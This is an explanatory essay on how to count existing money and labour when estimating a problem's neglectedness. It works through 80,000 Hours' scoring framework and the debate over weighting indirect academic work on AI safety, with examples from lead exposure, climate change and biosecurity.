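# How to count existing resources when judging how neglected a problem is

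## What a neglectedness estimate measures and why the resource total matters

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources already go to a problem. Donors, foundations and career advisers use it to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks from advanced AI, because it roughly indicates how much an additional dollar or worker would achieve. Every neglectedness estimate depends on a resource total, which is the sum of money, labour and other inputs that go to the problem, normally in a year. Every total depends on a counting rule, which specifies which resources to include and how much weight to give each. Two analysts who agree on who spends what can still disagree on how neglected a problem is if only one of them counts a government's research budget or a company's engineers.

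Neglectedness is one of three factors in a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) first devised. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that advises people on their careers. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of its resources would solve. Neglectedness is the amount of resources that the problem already gets. The three fit together as a product:

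good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It is useful because the pieces are easier to estimate than the whole. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk he gave as a researcher at Oxford, wrote the same product with derivatives, and in his version the last factor is simply 1/R, where R is the total amount of work going into the problem. Halve R, and the estimated value of the next dollar doubles, provided that the estimate of solvability stays put. (Solvability depends on R too, since it is the effect of doubling R, and much of the argument over indirect effort turns on this.)

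### Why existing resources matter

The estimate divides by R because returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt compares a problem to a goldfield. The first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground. Once the nuggets are gone, the next arrivals need shovels, and later ones need bigger teams and heavy machinery and work harder for each bit of gold. In AI safety, he says, writing the first book on superintelligence matters more than writing the 101st.

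*How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, uses the Malaria Consortium as an example. The charity sends treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest, so later donations save fewer lives. The guide also cites an estimate that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in the 2000s, in 2025 dollars. Organisations like Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

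How much the total should count depends on how fast returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks a logarithmic relationship is the most plausible: benefit = a + k × log R, where R is total resources and a and k are constants. Every doubling of resources then produces the same amount of progress, and the next dollar is worth k/R. If one problem gets $1 billion a year and an equally large and solvable one gets $10 billion, the progress that comes from a doubling costs an extra $1 billion a year for the first problem and $10 billion for the second.

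Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for this shape. Suppose that a field consists of many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about as many that need 10 to 100 units of work as need 100 to 1,000, and that the hard ones are no more valuable, on average, than the easy ones. People who solve the easiest first will get about the same benefit from each band of difficulty, but each band will take ten times as much work as the one before, so returns are logarithmic. He gets a similar curve if people know enough to start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work. Data on drug approvals in the United States offer some support. He notes that approvals have kept a roughly steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as the model predicts, though other causes may contribute.

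The argument is weaker early in a field's life, when returns may be higher than the logarithm implies, and late, when they may be lower. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Nobody knows how well such a headcount measures progress. If the square root is right for a young field, ten times the resources would cut the value of the next dollar by a factor of about 3.2 rather than 10, so a large total would be a weaker reason to avoid the field.

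Very small fields may even have increasing returns. 80,000 Hours says this is possible when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. The *Neglectedness* page on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, lists an essay by Saulius Šimčikas that attributes increasing returns to what it takes to start work on something new. A low resource total is encouraging only if other people have neglected the problem for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours accepts this but thinks that society often neglects things, including the interests of future generations, for bad reasons.

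### The scoring table

Spending varies so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores it on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. It puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold. In its table, 80,000 Hours labels this the "crowdedness score", but a higher number means a less crowded problem, so "neglectedness score" is a clearer name.

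| Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $100,000 | at most 1 | up to 1,000 | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 |

The rows imply three formulas, which also give scores for the values in between:

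- score = 22 − 2 log10(annual dollars)
- score = 12 − 2 log10(full-time staff)
- score = 18 − 2 log10(active supporters)

Oehlsen (2024), then managing director of Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that relevant spending on lead exposure was roughly $10–15 million a year. The midpoint, $12.5 million, has a base-10 logarithm of about 7.1, so the score is 22 − 2 × 7.1 = 7.8. Suppose a second analyst also counts laboratory research on how lead harms the body and private investment in lead-free products, and arrives at $125 million (an invented figure). The logarithm rises to 8.1 and the score drops to 5.8, even though the problem itself is the same. A tenfold difference in the total moves the score by two points anywhere on the scale, and a twofold difference moves it by 0.6.

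New spending also changes the score. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that its Lead Exposure Action Fund deployed $42 million in its first year. If the earlier spending continued, the annual total more than quadrupled and the score fell from 7.8 to about 6.5. The hypothetical change in counting rule moved the score by more than this.

80,000 Hours adds up a problem's scores for scale, solvability and neglectedness, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem leads by four points or more. It treats a gap of three or less as a close call. A tenfold miscount of resources shifts the neglectedness score by two points, which is half of that four-point margin, and a hundredfold miscount shifts it by all four.

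When money and staff point to different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one because it assumes that most of the resources lie there. This rule builds in an exchange rate between dollars and people. It gives the example of a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, which it mistakenly scores at 4, the score its own table gives for $1 billion, instead of 2. To avoid missing obscure efforts, it also assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, which in practice caps the score at 10.

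### Scale and resources must describe the same problem

A resource total needs a boundary around the problem, and the estimate of scale must use the same one. Narrowing the boundary almost always raises the neglectedness score, because part of a problem cannot receive more money than the whole. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on a broad problem, which gives a neglectedness score of 4, and $10 million of this goes to one part of it. That part alone scores 8. If it accounts for 1% of the harm, its scale score is four points lower than that of the whole, because scale also changes by two points per factor of ten, and this cancels the four points gained on neglectedness. An analyst who combines the scale of the whole with the spending on the part therefore overstates the combined score by four points. An analyst would make this mistake with AI by counting all the risk from advanced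 systems in the scale but only the grants for one kind of technical research in the resource total.

Oehlsen shows how to check whether spending and burden cover the same countries. She divides philanthropic spending on lead by the healthy life-years lost to it and gets about 45 cents per year lost, two orders of magnitude below the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Her spending figure covers only low- and middle-income countries, while the burden of 22 million life-years is global. But over 95% of that burden falls outside high-income countries, so the mismatch hardly affects the ratio.

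Narrow problems can rank above broad ones even when the boundaries match. 80,000 Hours observes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is a particularly promising part of global health. That result isn't wrong by itself, but it misleads when someone compares a carefully chosen narrow problem with a broad one. A motivated analyst could make almost any problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

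### What could enter the total for AI risk

For AI risk, many kinds of work are candidates for the total:

- grants from philanthropists to safety researchers and policy groups;
- safety teams inside AI companies;
- academic work on adjacent subjects, such as the robustness of machine-learning models;
- government programmes, among them the UK's AI Security Institute;
- capabilities research with safety spillovers, which is work meant to make AI systems more capable or more saleable that also reduces risk as a by-product.

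Funders do not offer a settled rule for choosing among these. Oehlsen counts money that targets the same problem through channels her organisation might also fund, and she typically leaves out private investment and basic research. For AI, that would exclude much of what companies and universities do. Her organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now describes neglectedness more loosely, saying that it prefers causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. A company's safety team would seem to count under that description, although a sentence on a web page may not reflect how staff calculate their estimates.

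The categories also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers. Adding up philanthropic, corporate and government budgets separately could count the same money twice, and the duplication would be hard to remove because the backers have not published their individual shares.

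### Annual spending and money held or pledged

The scoring table uses annual spending, which is a flow. Funding announcements often describe a stock, meaning money that somebody holds or has promised. The two can be far apart. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, but Manifund records no AI safety donations from it in 2025 and expects $250 million in 2026. If a hypothetical foundation had assets of $25 billion and paid out $250 million a year, its payout alone would put a problem at 5.2 on the scale, while entering its assets instead would give a score of 1.2.

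Multi-year pledges can also distort an annual total. Manifund mentions a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An analyst who counts the whole grant in one year doubles its weight. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured in 2025, not its spending that year. The group's principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding what it received to what those funders gave would count the same money twice.

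Stocks can still help predict future resources. Oehlsen includes in neglectedness the attention that a problem is likely to get later without her organisation's help, and a large endowment with a stated interest in AI safety is relevant to that. Past spending can matter too, depending on the kind of problem. 80,000 Hours explains that the relevant total for malaria bed nets, which last about two years, is the spending within that period, while for a malaria vaccine, which needs inventing only once, it is everything spent over the history of the research. Two problems that each get $100 million a year both score 6. If one has received that sum for fifty years and the other for five, their cumulative totals differ tenfold, and their scores would differ by two points if they were based on cumulative spending. The choice of period could matter when comparing nuclear war with AI risk, because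 a movement to reduce the risk of nuclear war has existed since the 1950s, while efforts on AI risk are much more recent.

There are three main approaches to the resource total. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people and organisations consciously trying to solve the problem, and relies on the solvability score to account for everything else. A second approach is to count all useful work, but to multiply indirect effort, which helps with the problem but is done for other reasons, by a relevance weight: its value as a fraction of that of direct effort. The third is to skip the total and judge directly what the next dollar would achieve, because, as *Against neglectedness* argues, even a shallow investigation of a cause is much better evidence than a general presumption in favour of neglected causes.

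## The case for counting only work aimed at the problem

80,000 Hours leaves indirect effort out of the total because it is hard to measure, and harder to adjust for how useful it is. In its example, ageing, only a few institutes with little money try to prevent the causes of physical ageing, as opposed to treating results such as cancer or stroke. Biomedical research as a whole gets far more funding. Little of that research targets ageing, but it answers related questions and produces better methods, and 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from it. Including this work would mean going through the world's biomedical budgets and judging how much each part contributes to a goal that most of the researchers weren't pursuing.

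Counting only the specialised institutes makes ageing look extremely neglected, so the estimate of solvability has to account for the research left out. If biomedical researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the budgets of a handful of institutes would add little, and solvability should be rated low.

80,000 Hours (2017) adopted this rule when it revised its framework in February 2017. It had previously tried to also count resources that might solve a problem by accident, which it says proved impractical. The same revision replaced a qualitative solvability score with the current definition, which is based on a doubling of resources. That change makes the narrower count defensible, because a general impression of how easy progress is can't show how much a small direct budget adds to a large indirect one.

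### When the two methods agree

An analyst could also use a weighted measure of effort, and 80,000 Hours expects this to give "roughly the same answer" if the analyst applies it consistently to neglectedness and solvability. A simple model can test the claim. Let D be direct effort, I indirect effort and w the relevance weight, and suppose that returns are logarithmic:

progress = k × ln(D + wI)

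The constant k measures how easily effort of any kind makes progress on the problem. Differentiating with respect to D gives the value of one more direct dollar, k/(D + wI). Both methods should give this value.

If resources are counted with the weighted total, neglectedness is 1/(D + wI). Solvability is the progress from a small proportional increase in that total, divided by that proportional increase, which equals k. Multiplying the two gives k/(D + wI).

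Counting only direct effort raises neglectedness to 1/D. But a 1% increase in D raises the weighted total by less than 1%, so solvability falls to k × D/(D + wI). The product of the two is again k/(D + wI). The methods therefore agree exactly, provided that an analyst who counts only direct effort also multiplies solvability by D/(D + wI), the direct share of the weighted total.

Suppose that direct effort is $100 million a year, indirect effort is $10 billion, and a dollar of indirect effort is worth 5% as much as a dollar of direct effort. The indirect effort is then equivalent to $500 million of direct effort, which makes the weighted total $600 million, six times the direct effort alone. An analyst who counts only the $100 million but uses a solvability estimate based on the $600 million overstates the value of the next dollar sixfold, or by about 1.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

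The scoring rubric is based on a full doubling rather than a small increase, which complicates this a little. Doubling the weighted total from $600 million to $1.2 billion produces progress of k × ln 2, or 0.69k. Doubling direct effort raises the weighted total from $600 million to $700 million and produces k × ln(7/6), or 0.154k. If doubling the weighted total would solve 1% of the problem, which scores 4 on the rubric, doubling direct effort would solve about 0.22%.

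| Method | Resources counted | Neglectedness score | Solvability score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | $600 million | 4.44 | 4.00 | 8.44 |
| Direct effort, solvability adjusted | $100 million | 6.00 | 2.69 | 8.69 |
| Direct effort, solvability not adjusted | $100 million | 6.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The two consistent methods now differ by a factor of about 1.33, or 0.25 points, because each averages the value of a dollar over the whole doubling, and an extra $600 million runs further into diminishing returns than an extra $100 million. Counting only direct effort is more accurate here, giving 92% of the true value of the next dollar compared with 69% for the weighted total. The gap between the methods cannot exceed a factor of 1.44, or 0.32 points, however large the indirect effort is. Analysts who apply both methods properly will therefore get "roughly the same answer", and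 the serious error is the one in the third row of the table.

### What the analyst still has to know

The direct-effort rule makes neglectedness easier to estimate, but the adjustment to solvability depends on wI, which was too hard to measure in the first place. In the example, a relevance weight of 0.005 would give a weighted total of $150 million, and a weight of 0.5 would give $5.1 billion. The value of the next dollar differs 34-fold between these cases, or about three points. Someone who counts only direct effort would enter $100 million in both cases, and all the uncertainty would go into the solvability score.

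The best argument for the direct-effort rule is that indirect work can be easier to account for when estimating solvability. In some fields, evaluators can estimate solvability from past results. 80,000 Hours points out that past work on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis gives a sense of how many lives more health spending would save. Those results already reflect whatever governments, companies and academic researchers were doing at the time, so evaluators don't have to estimate a separate relevance weight for that work.

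This argument is much weaker for problems that require new techniques. 80,000 Hours says evaluators usually assign solvability for these problems by judgement, ideally with the help of a survey of experts. An expert asked "how solvable is this?" may well answer with something like k, which reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. 80,000 Hours also discusses ageing this way when explaining solvability. It notes that many scientists believe ageing is very hard to solve, which is a reason for a low k. The volume of biomedical research is a separate reason for a low score, but an evaluator who has already marked ageing down for difficulty could easily forget to mark it down again for this.

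Indirect effort can also change while direct effort stays the same. If the $10 billion in the example grew to $20 billion, the weighted total would rise to $1.1 billion and the value of the next direct dollar would fall by almost half. But the neglectedness score would stay at 6, so the analyst would have to notice the growth and take about another half point off solvability.

All of this assumes that direct and indirect work draw on the same pool of opportunities, which may be wrong. If progress were instead a × ln D + b × ln I, with separate constants a and b for direct and indirect work, the value of the next direct dollar would be a/D regardless of how much indirect work was done. Counting only direct effort would then be correct, with no adjustment for indirect effort. Parts of ageing research may be closer to this case. *How to evaluate neglectedness and tractability of aging* argues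 that the hardest problems in the field are often the most neglected, although researchers must solve them to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year. If conventional biomedical research mostly avoids those problems, its budget is a poor measure of how crowded they are, and it would be a mistake to cut their solvability in proportion to all biomedical research.

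### Counting neglectedness more than once

An evaluator who counts existing resources correctly can still give the total too much weight. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned in 2016 that importance, neglectedness and tractability overlap as people commonly define them. A neglected problem may also score well on importance, because it remains serious when nobody is dealing with it, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches yet. Most of the case for working on it may then rest on the single observation that it is neglected.

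On the scoring scale, a problem that gets a tenth of the resources of an otherwise identical problem should score two points higher. If an evaluator also adds two points for tractability because the easy opportunities are still there, the estimated advantage wrongly grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. Two more points for scale would make it a thousandfold.

Wiblin's remedy is to rate each factor while holding the others fixed. He suggests asking how important and how tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how it compares in importance and tractability with equally neglected problems. The evaluator has to make the same adjustment for every problem on the list.

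The remedy needs care when combined with the direct-effort rule, which 80,000 Hours adopted the following year. "How tractable would it be if nobody were working on it?" is a question about k, which is the right measure of solvability for a weighted total. But an evaluator who counts only direct effort must lower solvability to account for existing indirect effort, and imagining that nobody works on the problem leaves that effort out. In the example, this would reproduce the sixfold error. Wiblin's other question works better, as long as "equally neglected" means an equal amount of direct effort. The evaluator can then compare two problems that each get $100 million of direct effort and rate the one with a larger amount of useful indirect work as less solvable.

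Measuring importance can lead to a similar error. 80,000 Hours defines solvability at one point as the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and at another as the fraction of the *remaining* problem. Suppose a disease would cause 10 units of harm if nobody acted, causes 5 today, and would cause 4 if the effort doubled. Doubling the effort would then solve 10% of the original problem, or 20% of what remains. Multiplying 10 by 10% or 5 by 20% gives the correct benefit of one unit. But an evaluator who follows Wiblin's first question on importance and then uses the remaining problem for solvability multiplies 10 by 20% and gets double the true benefit.

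### Whether evaluators adjust solvability in practice

If evaluators followed the method, their published scorings would probably include a direct-only total and a solvability estimate visibly lowered to account for the work left out. None of the examples below has both, and several don't use a direct-only total.

In its 2016 climate change profile, 80,000 Hours put total spending at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, then marked this down to an "effective" $10–100 billion, because much of the money would have been spent for other reasons, did not focus on extreme risks or was poorly allocated (quoted in Martin Hare Robertson's *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, 2019). The effective figure is a weighted total, with a weight of about a tenth. 80,000 Hours gave neglectedness a score of 2. It gave solvability 4 out of 8, with a comment that free-riding makes coordination difficult while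 some options, such as efficiency, are straightforward. The comment doesn't mention the markdown.

The omission might be harmless, since a weighted total needs no reduction in solvability, but the first reason for the markdown is a problem. Money spent for other reasons can still use up good opportunities, and the direct-effort rule lets an analyst leave it out only if they lower solvability to compensate. 80,000 Hours may have done so, but the published comment gives no sign of it.

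Hare Robertson's proposed revision shows how easily neglectedness and solvability can be scored from different funding totals. He wanted to raise solvability from 4 to 6, based on what doubling climate investment would achieve. Actual investment was $463 billion a year, or $13.9 trillion over thirty years. A list of 80 solutions from Project Drawdown, a group that studies ways to cut emissions, would cost $29.6 trillion and prevent about 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly all the emissions he expected in that period. Doubling investment would therefore pay for a large part of the list. But a neglectedness score of 2 represents $10 billion a year, so the solvability score should reflect what another $10 billion a year would achieve. His calculation adds 46 times as much. If results are proportional to money, as he assumes, this mismatch adds about 3.3 points to the solvability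 score.

He also proposed a higher neglectedness score of 4, arguing that climate change needs so much investment that even large sums leave it underfunded. A commenter objected that this removes cost from a measure of cost-effectiveness. The commenter said that people can define neglectedness relative to need, but they must then also redefine scale or solvability. Otherwise, multiplying the three factors no longer gives the good done per extra dollar.

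An older 80,000 Hours scoring of AI risk looks closer to the direct-effort rule. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, reports a total of $9 million a year and a solvability score of 4, meaning that doubling the total would reduce the risk by 1%. Climate change also scored 4. Read literally, the scores mean that another $9 million a year would solve 1% of AI risk, while solving 1% of climate change would take at least another $10 billion. Each dollar spent on AI risk would then remove over a thousand times as large a share of the problem. If the evaluators had those sums in mind, that is a striking claim, but they might equally have given both problems a 4 because they judged them about equally hard.

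More recent profiles describe solvability in words, which makes an adjustment harder to check. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis estimates current spending at billions of dollars a year, or about $1 billion after a quality adjustment. He compares this with the tens of millions a year spent on AI safety. On the scoring table, $1 billion gives a 4 and tens of millions give between 6 and 8. But Lewis's biological total includes a discounted share of conventional biosecurity, and he makes no comparable allowance for work adjacent to AI safety, so some of the gap could come from the counting rule.

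Lewis does consider existing work when he judges solvability, but mostly as an advantage. He sees promise in complementing the large biosecurity portfolio and directing more of it towards the worst catastrophes. If he is right, indirect effort makes some direct work more valuable, whereas in the logarithmic model it makes direct work less valuable. For example, a small team could improve a government disease-surveillance programme that it could never afford to build.

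80,000 Hours' *Land use reform*, on efforts to loosen restrictions on dense housing in expensive cities, comes closest to stating the adjustment. It warns that construction companies, landowners and others may be lobbying out of sight, which would make it harder for an additional person to change the outcome. That is the right reason to lower the solvability score. But the solvability summary mentions only established opposition and expert support. 80,000 Hours instead counts the hidden lobbying in its resource total, which it puts at $100 million or more because the potential profits are so large. A footnote to the same estimate says over $10 million, a difference of two points on the neglectedness scale.

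For climate change, 80,000 Hours has since switched to an unweighted total. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* puts current spending at over $640 billion a year, and its summary does not discount that figure. It also rates the problem as more tractable than many other global catastrophic risks, because progress is easy to measure and there is plenty of experience of what works. A reader who compared this profile with the one on biological risk would be comparing an unweighted total with a quality-adjusted one.

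None of this proves that the rankings are wrong, since 80,000 Hours doesn't derive them mechanically from scores. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a staff member says the lists depend on their own views, colleagues' opinions and, to a large extent, the previous lists. The staff may well allow for indirect effort, but outside readers can't check how much.

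## The case for counting all useful work, weighted by relevance and quality

An analyst who leaves indirect effort out of the resource total has to allow for it in solvability, where readers can't easily check the adjustment. The analyst can instead include indirect effort in the total and state its weight. Leech (2020) tried this for AI safety in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post that later estimates of the field's size often link to.

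He began with the headline figures that had helped convince him to work on AI safety, such as a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world worked on it. He came to think these figures were too low because they left out academics whose research helps with safety but is done for other reasons. A 2018 funding total of about $9 million had a footnote with the same caveat.

Leech argues from three premises: the dedicated field is small even compared with a single academic subfield; some research on making AI more capable overlaps with short-term safety, which aims to make existing systems reliable; and some short-term safety work overlaps with the long-term problem of controlling systems far more advanced than today's. Robustness is an example of the first overlap, because a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and a poor product.

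The second overlap is more controversial and rests on what he calls the mid-term safety hypothesis. The weak form holds that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means helping to keep an extremely advanced system's actions close to human-friendly goals. The very weak form holds only that the work will help somehow, for instance by convincing sceptical specialists that there is a problem. His clearest example is transparency research, which gives people more direct access to what a learned system is doing. Many academics were already pursuing it, and six of eleven alignment proposals in a recent survey relied on it.

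### From 90,000 academics to 171

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the part of their work that is relevant to long-term safety, SR, he used this filter:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
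- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first product is capabilities research multiplied by both overlaps. The second is multiplied by only one overlap because its research is already about short-term safety. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the number of relevant people.

Leech put his own values in an online model and told readers to replace them with theirs. With values invented for illustration (C = 90%, S = 5%, CS = 5% and SL = 10%), the capabilities term is 0.45% and the safety term is 0.5%, so SR is 0.95%, or 855 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that a unit of adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of explicit work on AGI, which makes those 855 academics equivalent to 171 dedicated researchers.

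For comparison, a review of the dedicated field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. With these values, academia contributes at least as much as the people who work on the problem deliberately. Leech wanted a lower bound, so he left out industry and all non-technical academics, and he counted safety-focused university centres as part of the dedicated field. He also gave academia no credit for its supply of senior researchers who can train others, its influence on policy or its access to government money.

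The result depends heavily on SL, which appears in both products and can be taken outside the bracket:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

In the illustration, the bracket is 9.5%, or 8,550 academics whose work has something to do with short-term safety. SL is the share of them counted as relevant. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the number of relevant academics falls from 855 to about 86, and the number of dedicated equivalents falls from 171 to about 17. The total number of academics is the easiest input to check, but it matters much less. Going from the bottom to the top of Leech's range only changes the result from 160 to 196 dedicated equivalents.

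Choosing a value for SL means predicting how advanced AI will work and which of today's problems will still matter then. Leech acknowledges that relevance would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be separate classes of problem. He adds that the value of academic work depends on when AGI arrives, because universities are slow. Two analysts with different views about AI will therefore get different resource totals from the same data, even though the total is supposed to be the more factual part of a neglectedness estimate.

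Analysts can also easily apply the same discount twice. They might choose a low SL because most academics aren't trying to solve the AGI problem, and then take off another 80% for the same reason. SL should exclude work that doesn't bear on the problem, and the discount should adjust for how much the remaining work achieves. Analysts also need to specify what a quoted weight applies to. In the illustration, the relevance weight is 20% per relevant academic but 0.19% per AI academic.

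Leech reported high confidence that the academic contribution was notable, but low confidence in the particular estimates. After reading the comments, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems a fair verdict on the method too, since it shows which guess matters most but can't provide a value for it.

### Nominal and weighted totals

A nominal total also uses weights, although it looks more objective than guesses about relevance. It gives a weight of one to every person or dollar inside the boundary and zero to everything outside. Counting only direct effort is the special case in which all indirect effort gets zero. The table applies several rules to the illustration, using 110 dedicated researchers and the 80,000 Hours formula for full-time staff.

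| Counting rule | Researchers counted | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effort only | 110 | 7.9 |
| Weighted total, SL = 1% | 127 | 7.8 |
| Weighted total, SL = 10% | 281 | 7.1 |
| Nominal total with relevant academics, SL = 10% | 965 | 6.0 |
| Nominal total with all AI academics | 90,110 | 2.1 |

The two nominal totals differ by almost four points, because some 89,000 people count either fully or not at all depending on where the boundary is drawn. A tenfold change in SL moves the weighted total by only 0.7 points. Weighting makes a badly placed boundary matter less, since an academic who is barely relevant adds little even if included. But weighting doesn't help if the weight for a very large group is wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the weight for all AI academics had been 2% instead of 0.19%, they would have added the equivalent of 1,800 dedicated researchers.

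An analyst who uses a weighted total shouldn't also mark solvability down for the same outside work.

### How much dedicated work is worth

The main disagreement in the comments on Leech's post was over how much to discount academic work. One commenter, Buck, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought academic work probably deserved a larger discount. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He would much rather have had the dedicated field's output of the past ten years than everyone else's.

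Buck suggested working backwards from the total value of each group's contributions. He guessed that dedicated researchers supplied about 70% of the value, and said this implied a discount much bigger than 80%. In the illustration, if 110 dedicated researchers account for 70%, everyone else is equivalent to about 47 more. Spread over 855 relevant academics, that is a weight of 5.5%, or a discount of nearly 95%, as he said. But if SL is 1%, there are only 86 relevant academics, and the same 47 equivalents imply a weight of 55%. A guess about total value therefore determines only the product of relevance and effectiveness, not each factor separately.

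A neglectedness estimate needs only the product. If direct effort supplies 70% of the value, the weighted total is direct effort divided by 0.7, and the score falls by 0.3 points however many academics there are. An analyst who counts only direct effort should instead multiply solvability by the same 70%. Buck's approach is attractive because it replaces five judgements with one, but that judgement still concerns a decade of research whose value nobody had measured. Leech declared a conflict of interest as a PhD student, and people in the dedicated field have the opposite conflict.

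Leech checked his model by listing academic work that had proved useful for alignment. The list included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour, and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs designed to make it fail. Buck counted nine academic contributions over about two decades and pointed out that Leech rated two pieces of dedicated alignment work from one recent year as more significant. That is hard to reconcile with academic and dedicated work being roughly equally productive. Leech replied that he had listed only work he had come across, and that if even he could think of nine examples, there were probably many more. Neither side had a systematic list, so the comparison is weak evidence for either view.

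Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes if the researcher doesn't know why it might matter for AI risk. He could imagine a 10% reduction and wouldn't be too surprised by a 98% one. Replacing the 80% discount with these figures turns the 855 academics into the equivalent of 770 or 17 dedicated researchers. Vojta argued that if motive matters that much, persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons could produce huge gains, so he didn't conclude that academia should be ignored.

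Another objection is to the capabilities half of the filter. One commenter wanted to judge research by how it changes the balance between safety and capabilities, and thought that most mainstream AI research was neutral or favoured capabilities. On this view, research that improves robustness a little and capabilities a lot might deserve no credit. Dropping the capabilities term from the illustration reduces 855 academics to 450, and 171 equivalents to 90. This is a smaller change than the one from SL, but giving some of the work a negative weight would reduce the total further.

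### Spillovers exist for nearly every problem

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's central point but observed that it applies to most of the problems his organisation compares, so adjacent work should lower AI safety's ranking only if AI safety benefits from it more than other problems do. Another commenter made the same point, arguing that it would be odd to say animal welfare isn't neglected because a huge academic field studies animals, although some of that research bears on which animals are sentient.

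The reasoning is sound if spillovers are proportional to direct effort. Suppose one problem gets $10 million a year of direct effort and another gets $1 billion, and each direct dollar comes with another $5 of useful outside work. Counting that work raises both totals sixfold and lowers both scores by 1.6 points, so the gap between them stays at four points.

But Todd also expected the effect to be larger for causes that look very small. If both problems instead get $50 million worth of outside help, their totals become $60 million and $1.05 billion. The ratio between them falls from 100 to about 17, which reduces the gap from 4 points to 2.5. Todd thought spillovers probably did make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, though perhaps not relative to global priorities research, a small academic field that studies how to compare causes. For this reason, he welcomed estimates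 of indirect effort. Counting one problem's indirect effort but not another's would bias the comparison more than ignoring both.

Leech didn't think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety either. Even with academia included, the field was tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities. But he insisted that the field's absolute size matters for decisions within it, however it ranks against other problems. Someone choosing a research topic needs to know whether thousands of capable people are about to start working on it, because those people may solve it anyway.

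### Where the weights could come from

Leech used headcounts because they were easy to get, agreed that value would be a better basis, and asked for any proxy for productivity on the real problem. Several proxies are possible, but none is easy to use.

The most direct way to set relevance weights is to ask experts. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a post that links to Leech's, describes a method in which several people estimate how valuable projects are relative to each other, and an analyst uses their answers to place all the projects on one scale. To get a relevance weight the same way, experts could say how many years of work by a typical academic in robustness they would exchange for one year of work by a dedicated safety researcher. The post warns that this method takes a lot of time and is hard for outsiders to follow. It also recommends a procedure for group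 estimates in which participants write down their numbers and reasons separately, read each other's reasons and then revise. This would at least show whether experts disagree by a factor of two or of fifty.

Another possibility is to count outputs and adjust them for quality. *Thresholds* suggests counting papers, research insights, policy engagement or mentoring this way. This is manageable when everything is in the same unit, but an analyst who has to compare a paper with a year of mentoring needs relative valuations again.

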